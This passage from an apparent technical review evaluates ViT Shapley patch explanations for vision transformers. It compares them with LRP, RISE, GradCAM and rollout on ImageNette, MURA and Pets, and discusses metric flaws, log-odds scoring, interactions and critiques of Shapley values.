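| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

LRP here is the method of Chefer and colleagues. ViT Shapley has the best score in every column, and its leads exceed the 95 per cent margins of error. The insertion scores on ImageNette are close together because the task is easy. The objects are large, so even inserting patches in a random order soon reveals enough to identify them. The deletion scores differ more. ViT Shapley improves on a random order by 0.260, compared with 0.172 for LRP and 0.014 for GradCAM.

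On ImageNette insertion, rollout and GradCAM did worse than a random order. Their top patches may still be relevant. Random patches come from all over the image and may quickly show parts of everything in it, while a compact map starts with many neighbouring patches that repeat the same information.

A method can also score poorly because of how it was adapted to patches. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image. In their main comparison, Covert and colleagues computed it from the patch tokens, and its ImageNette deletion score was 0.942, hardly better than random. When they computed it from the pixels in an appendix, the score improved to 0.779, level with LRP, so the main comparison understates how well SmoothGrad can perform.

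### Other classes, datasets and model sizes

Explaining a class other than the true one is harder. The next table gives averages over the nine other classes in ImageNette. It leaves out rollout, which produces a single map for all classes.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.093 | 0.001 |
| RISE | 0.023 | 0.002 |
| GradCAM | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| LRP | 0.004 | 0.022 |
| Random order | 0.005 | 0.005 |

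LRP's deletion score is more than four times that of a random order. Its maps are often similar for different classes, so its map of "parachute" for a photograph of a tench may still highlight the fish. Hiding the fish first raises the probability of every other class, including "parachute". ViT Shapley finds patches that support the other class, and its insertion score is four times that of RISE.

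The pattern is the same on MURA. When Covert and colleagues explained the "abnormal" class for X-rays that the classifier labelled normal, the insertion scores were 0.580 for ViT Shapley, 0.406 for RISE and 0.169 for both LRP and a random order.

ViT Shapley's lead in ImageNette deletion also holds for smaller and larger classifiers. The last column is for a ViT-Base classifier that was trained with masking from the start and so needs no surrogate.

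| Method | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | ViT-Base trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.457 | 0.591 | 0.691 | 0.742 | 0.736 |
| RISE | 0.602 | 0.752 | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.793 |
| LRP | 0.648 | 0.695 | 0.779 | 0.869 | 0.806 |
| Attention rollout | 0.698 | 0.814 | 0.880 | 0.928 | 0.903 |
| GradCAM | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.898 |
| Random order | 0.907 | 0.934 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.957 |

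RISE achieves 68 per cent of ViT Shapley's improvement over a random order with ViT-Tiny, but only 35 per cent with ViT-Base and ViT-Large. This may be because nearly all of RISE's random sets show about half of the patches. A larger model may still be confident with half of the image, so those sets would provide little information about which patches matter.

The closest result is on Pets, where RISE scored 0.946 on insertion and ViT Shapley 0.945, a difference well within the margins of about 0.005. Covert and colleagues overlook this tie when they write that ViT Shapley outperforms the other methods on Pets in everything except faithfulness for the true class. ViT Shapley led clearly on deletion, scoring 0.388 against 0.466 for LRP and 0.505 for RISE.

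### Running times

| Method | Images per batch | ImageNette, ms per image | MURA, ms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 16 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Attention rollout | 16 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| GradCAM | 1 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| LRP | 1 | 1,551.4 | 155.7 |
| RISE | 1 | 8,213.4 | 8,171.1 |

These times favour ViT Shapley in two ways. Covert and colleagues ran it on 16 images at once but ran GradCAM, LRP and RISE on one image at a time, which uses a graphics card less efficiently. They also timed how long each method took to produce maps for all classes. ViT Shapley's explainer produces them in one pass, whereas GradCAM and LRP need a separate backward pass for each class.

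Most users want a map for only one class, and the MURA times are a better guide for them. For GradCAM and LRP, these times are about a tenth of the ImageNette times, which suggests that they cover one map per image instead of ten. By the MURA times, ViT Shapley is between two and three times as fast as GradCAM, rather than 27 times, and the larger batches may explain part of the remaining gap. Its speed advantage over RISE is much more certain, because RISE needs 2,000 runs of the classifier regardless of the number of classes. All of these figures exclude the time to train the explainer.

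### Using the same surrogate for training and testing

In most of these results, the surrogate's predictions both define the game that the explainer learns and determine the test scores. The explainer could therefore benefit from learning quirks of this particular network, whereas none of the other methods trains on the surrogate's predictions.

The tests also favour Shapley values more generally. If every patch changed the probability by a fixed amount, regardless of which other patches were visible, ordering the patches by Shapley value would give the best possible insertion and deletion scores. In practice, the effects of patches are not perfectly additive, but a method that fits an additive approximation to the surrogate's predictions still has an advantage when those predictions are used to score it. That advantage is reasonable if the aim is to explain the surrogate, but it makes the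 scores weaker evidence about the original classifier.

To check for this problem, Covert and colleagues trained another classifier, the evaluator, on partial images and did not use it to train the explainer. They removed between 1 and 182 of the top-ranked patches from every image in the ImageNette test set and measured the evaluator's accuracy. Accuracy fell fastest with ViT Shapley's ranking, as it had with the surrogate. It also rose fastest with ViT Shapley's ranking when they instead inserted the top patches first.

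The explainer's lead therefore doesn't come only from quirks of one network. But the evaluator was trained on the same photographs with the same kind of masking, so it could share any tendency that such training encourages, such as recognising a tench from an angler's face. The earlier test with edited photographs, which uses the original classifier, would be a more independent check.

### What the retraining test measures

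ViT Shapley did less well in ROAR. When Covert and colleagues blacked out the top-ranked patches and trained new classifiers on the altered images, rankings from several other methods reduced accuracy more than ViT Shapley's did.

They attribute this to leakage, meaning that the pattern of missing patches reveals the class. They explained the true class of every image, including the test images, so the label influenced which patches were removed. If a method always removed the left half of a dog photograph and the right half of a cat photograph, a new classifier could label every image correctly from the position of the gap, even if nothing useful remained visible. A method whose maps differ more between classes can leak more, and ViT Shapley's maps differ more than most.

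To test this explanation, Covert and colleagues repeated the retraining without position vectors, so the transformer received the patches as an unordered collection. They removed the same number of patches under every ranking, so the model could no longer infer anything about the class from the missing patches. ViT Shapley's ranking now caused the fastest fall in accuracy when only a few patches were missing.

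This supports the leakage explanation but doesn't prove it. Removing the position vectors also stops the classifier from using the arrangement of the visible patches, such as an ear above an eye, and that could change the ranking of the methods too. The stated advantage for ViT-Base also covers only small numbers of deleted patches. With ViT-Small, Covert and colleagues report that ViT Shapley did best in every setting except deletion with retraining and position vectors.

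ViT Shapley also did best when top-ranked patches were inserted and the model was retrained with position vectors. However, leakage raises accuracy, which counts against a method in the deletion test but in its favour in the insertion test. If leakage explains the poor deletion result, it may also have inflated the insertion result.

Even without leakage, ROAR measures something different from the other tests, because the newly trained classifier can learn to use details that the original one ignored. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs only by their ears. A correct explanation would rank the ears as most important, and ROAR would remove them, but the new classifier could learn to recognise tails instead. Accuracy would then stay high even though the explanation was correct.

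### Why faithfulness hardly separates the methods

The faithfulness scores on ImageNette look odd.

| Method | True class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.711 | 0.672 |
| LRP | 0.705 | −0.680 |
| RISE | 0.704 | −0.681 |
| Attention rollout | 0.704 | no separate maps |
| SmoothGrad | 0.703 | −0.683 |
| GradCAM | 0.680 | −0.672 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.140 | −0.017 |

Methods with very different deletion scores have almost the same faithfulness for the true class, about 0.70, and most of them are also close to −0.68 for the other classes. The definition of faithfulness explains why. Suppose a map gives every patch the same positive score. The sum for a hidden set then depends only on how many patches it contains. Hiding more patches usually lowers the probability of the true class, so the sums correlate with the falls in probability even though the map contains no information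 about the image. In the three-patch game, equal scores have a faithfulness of 0.91, compared with 1.00 for the exact Shapley values.

The same thing happens with unequal scores if they are all positive. Let m be the mean of the patch scores and σ their standard deviation. The sum for a hidden set has two parts: m times the number of hidden patches, and the total of those patches' deviations from the mean. When the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d, the variances of the two parts are

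m² × d(d + 2)/12 and σ² × d/6.

With 196 patches, the number of hidden patches contributes 3,234 m² to the variance in the sums, and which patches are hidden contributes 32.7 σ². If the standard deviation σ is as large as the mean m, 99 per cent of the variance comes from the number of hidden patches.

Hiding patches usually raises the probability of a class other than the true one, because it removes the evidence for the true class. The falls in probability are then negative, so the same positive scores produce a negative correlation.

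Covert and colleagues didn't test a map with equal scores, but their other results fit this account. For the true class, the methods' results are still mostly close to each other, but the cluster moves to about 0.66 with ViT-Tiny, 0.79 with ViT-Small and 0.42 with ViT-Large. The result therefore depends much more on the classifier than on the explanation.

The account also changes how to interpret ViT Shapley's faithfulness of 0.672 for other classes, because a map that gave every patch the same negative score would reach about 0.68. The efficiency correction makes ViT Shapley's scores sum to the probability for the complete image minus the probability for the fully hidden one, and for these classes that difference is usually negative. Most of the apparent advantage over −0.68 therefore comes from having the right sign on average, which requires no information about individual patches.

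Leave-one-out scores, by contrast, can be positive or negative, so they need not track the number of hidden patches. The method's faithfulness is only 0.140 for the true class, although its insertion score of 0.969 is slightly better than LRP's.

Faithfulness is more informative on MURA. For abnormal X-rays, ViT Shapley reached 0.707 and LRP 0.646 (each ± about 0.015). For the "abnormal" class in normal X-rays, ViT Shapley reached 0.642, while methods that give patches positive scores had faithfulness between −0.45 and −0.48. Giving every patch the same negative score would reach only about 0.48, so the differences between ViT Shapley's patch scores must contribute to its result.

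Sensitivity-n avoids the problem by fixing the number of hidden patches. ViT Shapley did best overall for the true class, particularly for smaller sets, though leave-one-out did best for the largest sets. The sizes presumably count visible patches, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one patch from a nearly complete image. For other classes, RISE and leave-one-out came closer to ViT Shapley. These results are better evidence than those for faithfulness that ViT Shapley's scores have roughly the right relative sizes.

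### Later comparisons

In *Gnothi Seauton*, the retrained ViT Shapley explainers had worse deletion scores than the originals for all six image classifiers, including ViT-Base on ImageNette. The scores rose from 0.307 to 0.420 on MURA and from 0.388 to 0.496 on Pets. The insertion scores were close to the originals except on MURA, where the score fell from 0.971 to 0.932. This comparison also uses surrogates for testing, so the concern about using the same model to train and test the explainers remains.

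Two broader benchmarks from 2026 use other tests and include AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation with rules for the whole transformer. Neither includes ViT Shapley or LeGrad, so they cannot show whether ViT Shapley's lead holds against these newer methods.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. One of their tests, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object. Another, faithfulness correlation, works like sensitivity-n but hides 224 pixels at a time instead of whole patches. The results for ViT-Base were:

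| Method | Pointing game | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.93 | −0.001 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | −0.009 |
| RISE | 0.73 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | −0.023 |
| Random point | about 0.61 | not applicable |

GradCAM ranks first in the pointing game, although it was barely better than a random order in the ImageNette deletion test. Both studies applied it to the same layer, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference. The studies used different classifiers, but the tests also measure different things. The pointing game tests whether a single pixel lies on the object, while deletion uses the whole ranking to test which patches affect the prediction. A map could have its peak on the object and still rank the other 195 patches poorly.

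The pointing game is also easy to pass, because the boxes cover 59 per cent of the average image. A stricter version measures the fraction of a map's total score that lies within the exact outline of the object. On this measure, GradCAM gets 0.56 for ViT-Base, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues did not report it for AttnLRP, RISE or rollout.

Across all the classifiers, faithfulness correlation showed no significant difference between the 11 methods tested (p = 0.57). The metric's settings probably explain much of this. An image has 50,176 pixels, so hiding 224 random ones removes about 0.4 per cent of it and should hardly affect the prediction. Each correlation also uses only 20 random sets of pixels. If the scores were unrelated to the falls in the prediction, correlations from 20 sets would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is close to the measured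 spread between images of 0.22 to 0.25. The near-zero correlations are what chance would produce, so they don't show that all the explanations are equally good or equally bad.

The benchmark also replaces every score with its absolute value before testing, so a patch that counts strongly against the class is treated the same as one that strongly supports it. This discards the signs of AttnLRP's scores and would also discard those of ViT Shapley's.

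The other benchmark comes from a paper with the same lead author and overlapping data, so its results are not independent. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends relevance propagation to transformers such as Swin, which compute attention in windows or merge tokens between layers. It also adds a useful control for tests based on the object's position, a blob fixed at the centre of the image whatever the image shows. This blob beat every real method on two common measures of how well a map matches the box around the object.

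They also compared fast methods directly with Shapley values. They divided each of 50 images into segments and estimated the segments' Shapley values from 64 random orders. The table gives the rank correlation between those values and each method's scores.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
| GradCAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |

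The margins are about 0.06, so HiLRP and GradCAM are effectively tied on Swin-T and PVT-v2. Part of the disagreement with the Shapley values must come from sampling noise in those values. These correlations are lower than the nearly 0.8 for ViT Shapley's explainer, but the two can't be compared directly because the classifiers, the players and the way of hiding them all differ. The clearest result is that GradCAM agrees moderately with the Shapley values on Swin-T and hardly at all on EfficientViT-B2. Its poor deletion score on ViT-Base is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it works on other architectures.

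## Reading a finished patch map

The insertion and deletion tests use only the ranking of the patches. A Shapley map also shows the sign and size of each score, and both need careful interpretation.

### What one number means

A patch's score is its signed share of the change from v(none) to v(all) for one class. Suppose the probability of "tench" is 0.10 with every patch hidden and 0.90 with every patch visible. A patch with a score of 0.05 accounts for one sixteenth of the 0.80 rise. Scores add, so if the patches covering the fish total 0.50, they account for five eighths of the rise.

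A negative score means that revealing the patch lowers the probability on average. If all the negative scores in this map total −0.15, the positive ones must total 0.95. A score near zero can mean either no effect or effects that cancel out.

A patch map also depends on the starting point v(none), because its scores sum to the difference between the image's prediction and v(none). If v(none) is the classifier's average probability of "abnormal" over its dataset, say 0.60, then an X-ray that also gets 0.60 has patch scores that sum to zero, even though the classifier labels it abnormal.

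Colours can hide the size of the scores. Covert and colleagues use a palette with separate colours for positive and negative scores, and stretch it to the largest absolute score in each map. A map whose largest score is 0.01 therefore looks as vivid as one whose largest is 0.30. The shapiq software package estimates Shapley values, and its tutorial *Explaining a Vision Transformer* uses an image of random noise cut into nine patches. The scores add up to only 0.037 and the largest is 0.012, but on a stretched palette they would look like a strong explanation. A published map needs a numbered colour scale and the values of v(none) and v(all).

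Covert and colleagues also smooth the colours between patches. This makes the map look more detailed than it is, since each patch of 16 by 16 pixels has only one score.

### Comparing two classes

To find out why a classifier chose "tabby" over "Siamese", a reader can subtract the "Siamese" map from the "tabby" map. By additivity, the result is each patch's Shapley value for the difference between the two probabilities. A patch that scores 0.12 for "tabby" and −0.08 for "Siamese" contributes 0.20 to that difference, while a patch that scores 0.05 for both contributes nothing. The reader needs the original numbers for this, because each map has its own colour scale.

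Class probabilities sum to 1, so a patch that strongly supports one class lowers the probabilities of the others. The negative score for "Siamese" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch looks unlike a Siamese.

Maps for classes that are not in the image can show what the classifier might confuse. In examples from Covert and colleagues, grass supports "golf ball", the sky and its reflection in water support "parachute", and the metal handle of a petrol pump supports "French horn". These patches raise the probability of the wrong class, but usually not by enough to change the prediction. Suppose the probability of "golf ball" is 0.10 with nothing visible and 0.001 for the complete image. Its scores then total −0.099, even though the grass scores are positive. The explainer is less accurate for classes that are not in the image.

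### Probability or log-odds

ViT Shapley's game uses the class probability, which cannot exceed 1. Once a few patches have raised it to 0.99, further evidence can hardly change it. A game can instead use the log-odds,

log[ p / (1 − p) ],

which is zero at p = 0.50 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

| Probability before and after a patch appears | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
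|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

Suppose two patches each multiply the odds of "dog" by 81. Starting from 0.10, either patch alone raises the probability to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.9986. In the log-odds game, each patch adds 4.39 whether or not the other is visible. In the probability game, the first patch to appear adds 0.80 and the second adds only about 0.10, so each scores about 0.45 and the two look largely redundant.

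The choice between probability and log-odds can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the model gives a class a probability of 0.60 when only patch A is visible and 0.50 when only patch B is visible. Adding a third patch, C, raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.999. With three patches, the gap between the Shapley values of A and B is the average of the gaps in these two cases. A's value is therefore higher by 0.05 when computed from probabilities, but B's is higher by 0.95 when computed from log-odds.

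The classifier is usually very confident on ImageNette. Inserting patches in random order gave an average area under the probability curve of 0.951. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.99, that area means the rise comes, on average, after about nine of the 196 patches. The scores therefore mostly reflect what a patch adds when very few others are visible.

Log-odds also have problems. A change in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99999 raises the log-odds by 2.30, although few users would care about it. Small errors in the surrogate's extreme probabilities become large errors in the scores. The scores for "tabby" and "Siamese" no longer add up to the score for "tabby or Siamese". Switching to log-odds also requires training a new explainer without the limit of −1 to 1 on its outputs.

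For questions about images, *MultiSHAP* (2025), a method for models that process images and text, uses another scale, the logit (raw score) of the answer. Logits don't level off as the probability approaches 1, but a patch that raises every answer's logit by the same amount receives credit even though it doesn't change any probability. The difference between two answers' logits avoids this problem because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

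Probability is better for dividing up the classifier's reported confidence, while log-odds are more useful for finding further evidence in an image it already classifies with high confidence.

### What a single score hides

The two games below produce identical maps.

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| v(A) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| v(B) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
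| v(both) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Shapley values of A and B** | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| **Interaction** | −0.80 | 0.80 |

Covering one patch has no effect in the first game and removes the whole rise in the second. The last row shows the difference. For two patches i and j and a set s that contains neither, the interaction is

Δ(s) = v(s with i and j) − v(s with i) − v(s with j) + v(s).

A negative value means that the patches overlap, and a positive value means that they contribute more together than separately. The Shapley interaction index averages these values in the same two stages as the Shapley value:

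Iᵢⱼ = (1/(d − 1)) × Σ Δ(s) / C(d−2, |s|).

With only two patches, each Shapley value is the patch's effect alone plus half the interaction. That is 0.80 − 0.40 in the first game and 0 + 0.40 in the second, so the scores match. *MultiSHAP* includes an extra factor of 1/2 in its interaction index, which would be −0.40 and 0.40 for these games, so interaction values are comparable only if they are calculated with the same formula.

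*MultiSHAP* calculates interactions between image patches and words, which can show whether a patch matters only together with a particular word in a question. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) applies a related index to models that match images with text. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) uses interactions to choose a small set of patches that explains a detected object. Choosing patches by Shapley value alone can select several with the same information and miss background patches that help the others.

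Interactions take a lot of computation at full resolution. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million groups of three, too many to show in one picture. Coarser patches keep the number manageable. The shapiq tutorial estimates all 36 pairwise interactions among nine patches with 50 runs of the classifier. With 16 blocks, the 65,536 runs that give exact Shapley values also give every interaction. The *shapiq* software (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) can calculate interactions in groups of any size for vision transformers.

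Pairs may still not be enough, since larger groups of blocks also mattered in the tests by Fumagalli and colleagues.

A reader who suspects that two regions interact can check quickly without computing the full index. This takes four runs of the surrogate: on the complete image, with each region hidden in turn, and with both hidden. The check measures the interaction only when the rest of the image is visible, but that is often the case of interest.

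### Anglers, parachutes and X-rays

The maps by Covert and colleagues often highlight the main object, in addition to the angler's face and the sky around a parachute mentioned earlier. On Pets, the high scores fall on distinctive features, such as a boxer's mouth or an Egyptian Mau's fur pattern, and rarely on the background. On MURA, Covert and colleagues report that their maps almost always highlight clear signs of abnormality, while the other methods do so only sometimes.

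The X-ray result is encouraging, but it rests on visual inspection. Covert and colleagues report no comparison with areas marked by radiologists. Even close agreement with those areas would show only that the visible abnormality contributes to the prediction. A mark at the edge of the film could also contribute, so a reader should check the total score outside the bone as well as the brightest area.

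A high score on the angler's face supports only the claim that, on average, including the face raises the surrogate's confidence in "tench". The original classifier may not use the face at all, as in the earlier fish-and-face example. The score also does not show whether the classifier would fail without the face, or how often it relies on faces in other photographs.

Combining scores over many images helps with the last question. Kang and colleagues averaged their ratio of outside to inside influence for each ImageNet class. For the version of ViT-Base trained on labelled images, correctly classified photographs averaged 4.99 for "space bar", 3.84 for "puck" and 3.35 for "ping-pong ball". A consistently high ratio suggests a pattern in the dataset rather than one odd photograph.

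However, credit outside the object isn't always a fault. Kang and colleagues point out that some of these objects occupy a single patch, so the classifier has to use the surroundings. They also found photographs in which the box around the object was wrong or incomplete. Their mammogram examples are more worrying, because some influential patches lay outside the breast, in chest fat.

Testing whether the original classifier relies on the background requires changing the background, for example by editing the image as described earlier for the angler's face. A tester could paste the parachute onto a forest, a street and a different sky, and leave the sky empty in another version. If the parachute probability drops on the street, the sky helps the classifier recognise parachutes. If it stays high for the empty sky, the sky may be enough by itself. Pasting can leave visible edges, so the tester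 should use the version with a different sky to check whether the editing alone changes the prediction.

New photographs avoid editing marks and show whether the problem affects accuracy. The tester could collect photographs of tench without anglers and of anglers with other fish, then measure how often the classifier misses the tench or wrongly predicts it. These photographs may also differ in other ways, such as lighting or the fish's position. If the edited images and the new photographs lead to the same conclusion, the evidence that the classifier relies on the background is much stronger than a map alone can provide.

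### Do the scores answer the user's question?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that Shapley values are a poor general-purpose measure of which inputs matter. Several of its objections apply to patch maps.

People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the prediction differs from v(none), the model's output with every patch hidden, which may not be an outcome anyone expected. Subtracting one class's map from another's partly helps, because the reader can choose the alternative class, but the result still measures the change from a fully hidden image.

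Redundant features are another problem, because duplicating one changes the scores of the others. In the earlier example, where either of a dog's ears is enough, each ear scores 0.40. Suppose one ear covers two patches, and either patch alone is also enough. All three patches then score 0.27, so the larger ear receives 0.53 and the smaller one 0.27, even though either ear is still enough. A vision transformer's patch grid is fixed in advance, so nobody can add duplicates to change the result, but an object's share of the credit can still depend on how many patches it covers.

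Kumar and colleagues also show that the scores can be uninformative when a model multiplies features. Suppose its output is the product of two independent features, each with a mean of zero. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5, despite their very different sizes. Interaction values would show that the whole output comes from the combination, but they wouldn't distinguish the two features either.

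Finally, readers can't tell from a positive score how to change the outcome. In one of their examples, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x scores 2, but raising x further would lower the output. Likewise, a high score for a dog's ear doesn't mean that a larger ear would raise the probability of "dog". The score compares a visible patch with a hidden one, and doesn't measure the effect of putting other content in the same place.

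Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a stronger objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. In small classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, they found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values.

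*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a clear example using a model with two yes/no features. Its outputs are rescaled here to look like probabilities. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is always 0.70. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 0.90 when feature 2 is "yes" and 0.10 when it is "no". All four combinations are equally common, and the input to explain has "yes" for both features.

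| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.60 |
| feature 1 | 0.70 |
| feature 2 | 0.80 |
| both | 0.70 |

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.10 when nothing else is known and lowers it by 0.10 when feature 2 is already known, and these average to zero. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.10, although it makes no difference once feature 1 is known to be "yes".

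The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the choice of game. Létoffé and colleagues agree, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to that choice. In the simplest version of their alternative, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a change to the widely used SHAP software that corrects some of the problems.

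This alternative addresses a different question, and it suits small models better than models that classify photographs. A guarantee would have to hold for every possible content of the hidden patches, including patterns that no camera would record. For a vision transformer, the set of patches needed to guarantee the prediction would probably include most of the image, so the scores would reveal little. The scores are also hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist for scores that respect relevance, even for some restricted classes of classifier.

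The example still shows that a score of zero does not prove a patch is irrelevant and that a positive score does not prove the prediction needs it, though patch maps are commonly read that way. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that the scores don't match the information from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to change the prediction. Direct testing is a better way to find out which patches could change the predicted class.

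### How people use the scores

Even a correct explanation can mislead someone who misunderstands it. In a 2020 study summarised by Kumar and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used tools including the SHAP software. Many participants misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a 2019 experiment, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

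Kumar and colleagues also describe fieldwork at a company where managers accepted a model because its most important features matched their expectations. When other features looked surprising, a data scientist explained that models don't approach data as people do. Readers can make the same mistake with patch maps. They may take a bright area on a fracture as confirmation that the classifier works, and a bright area elsewhere as a subtle sign that the radiologist missed. This mistake would be harder to make if readers wrote down, before looking at the map, which areas should matter and what result would count against the model.

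None of these studies tested patch maps from vision transformers, and Covert and colleagues evaluated ViT Shapley only computationally. For MURA, a direct test would compare how many of the classifier's wrong predictions radiologists catch, and how many correct ones they reject, with and without the maps.
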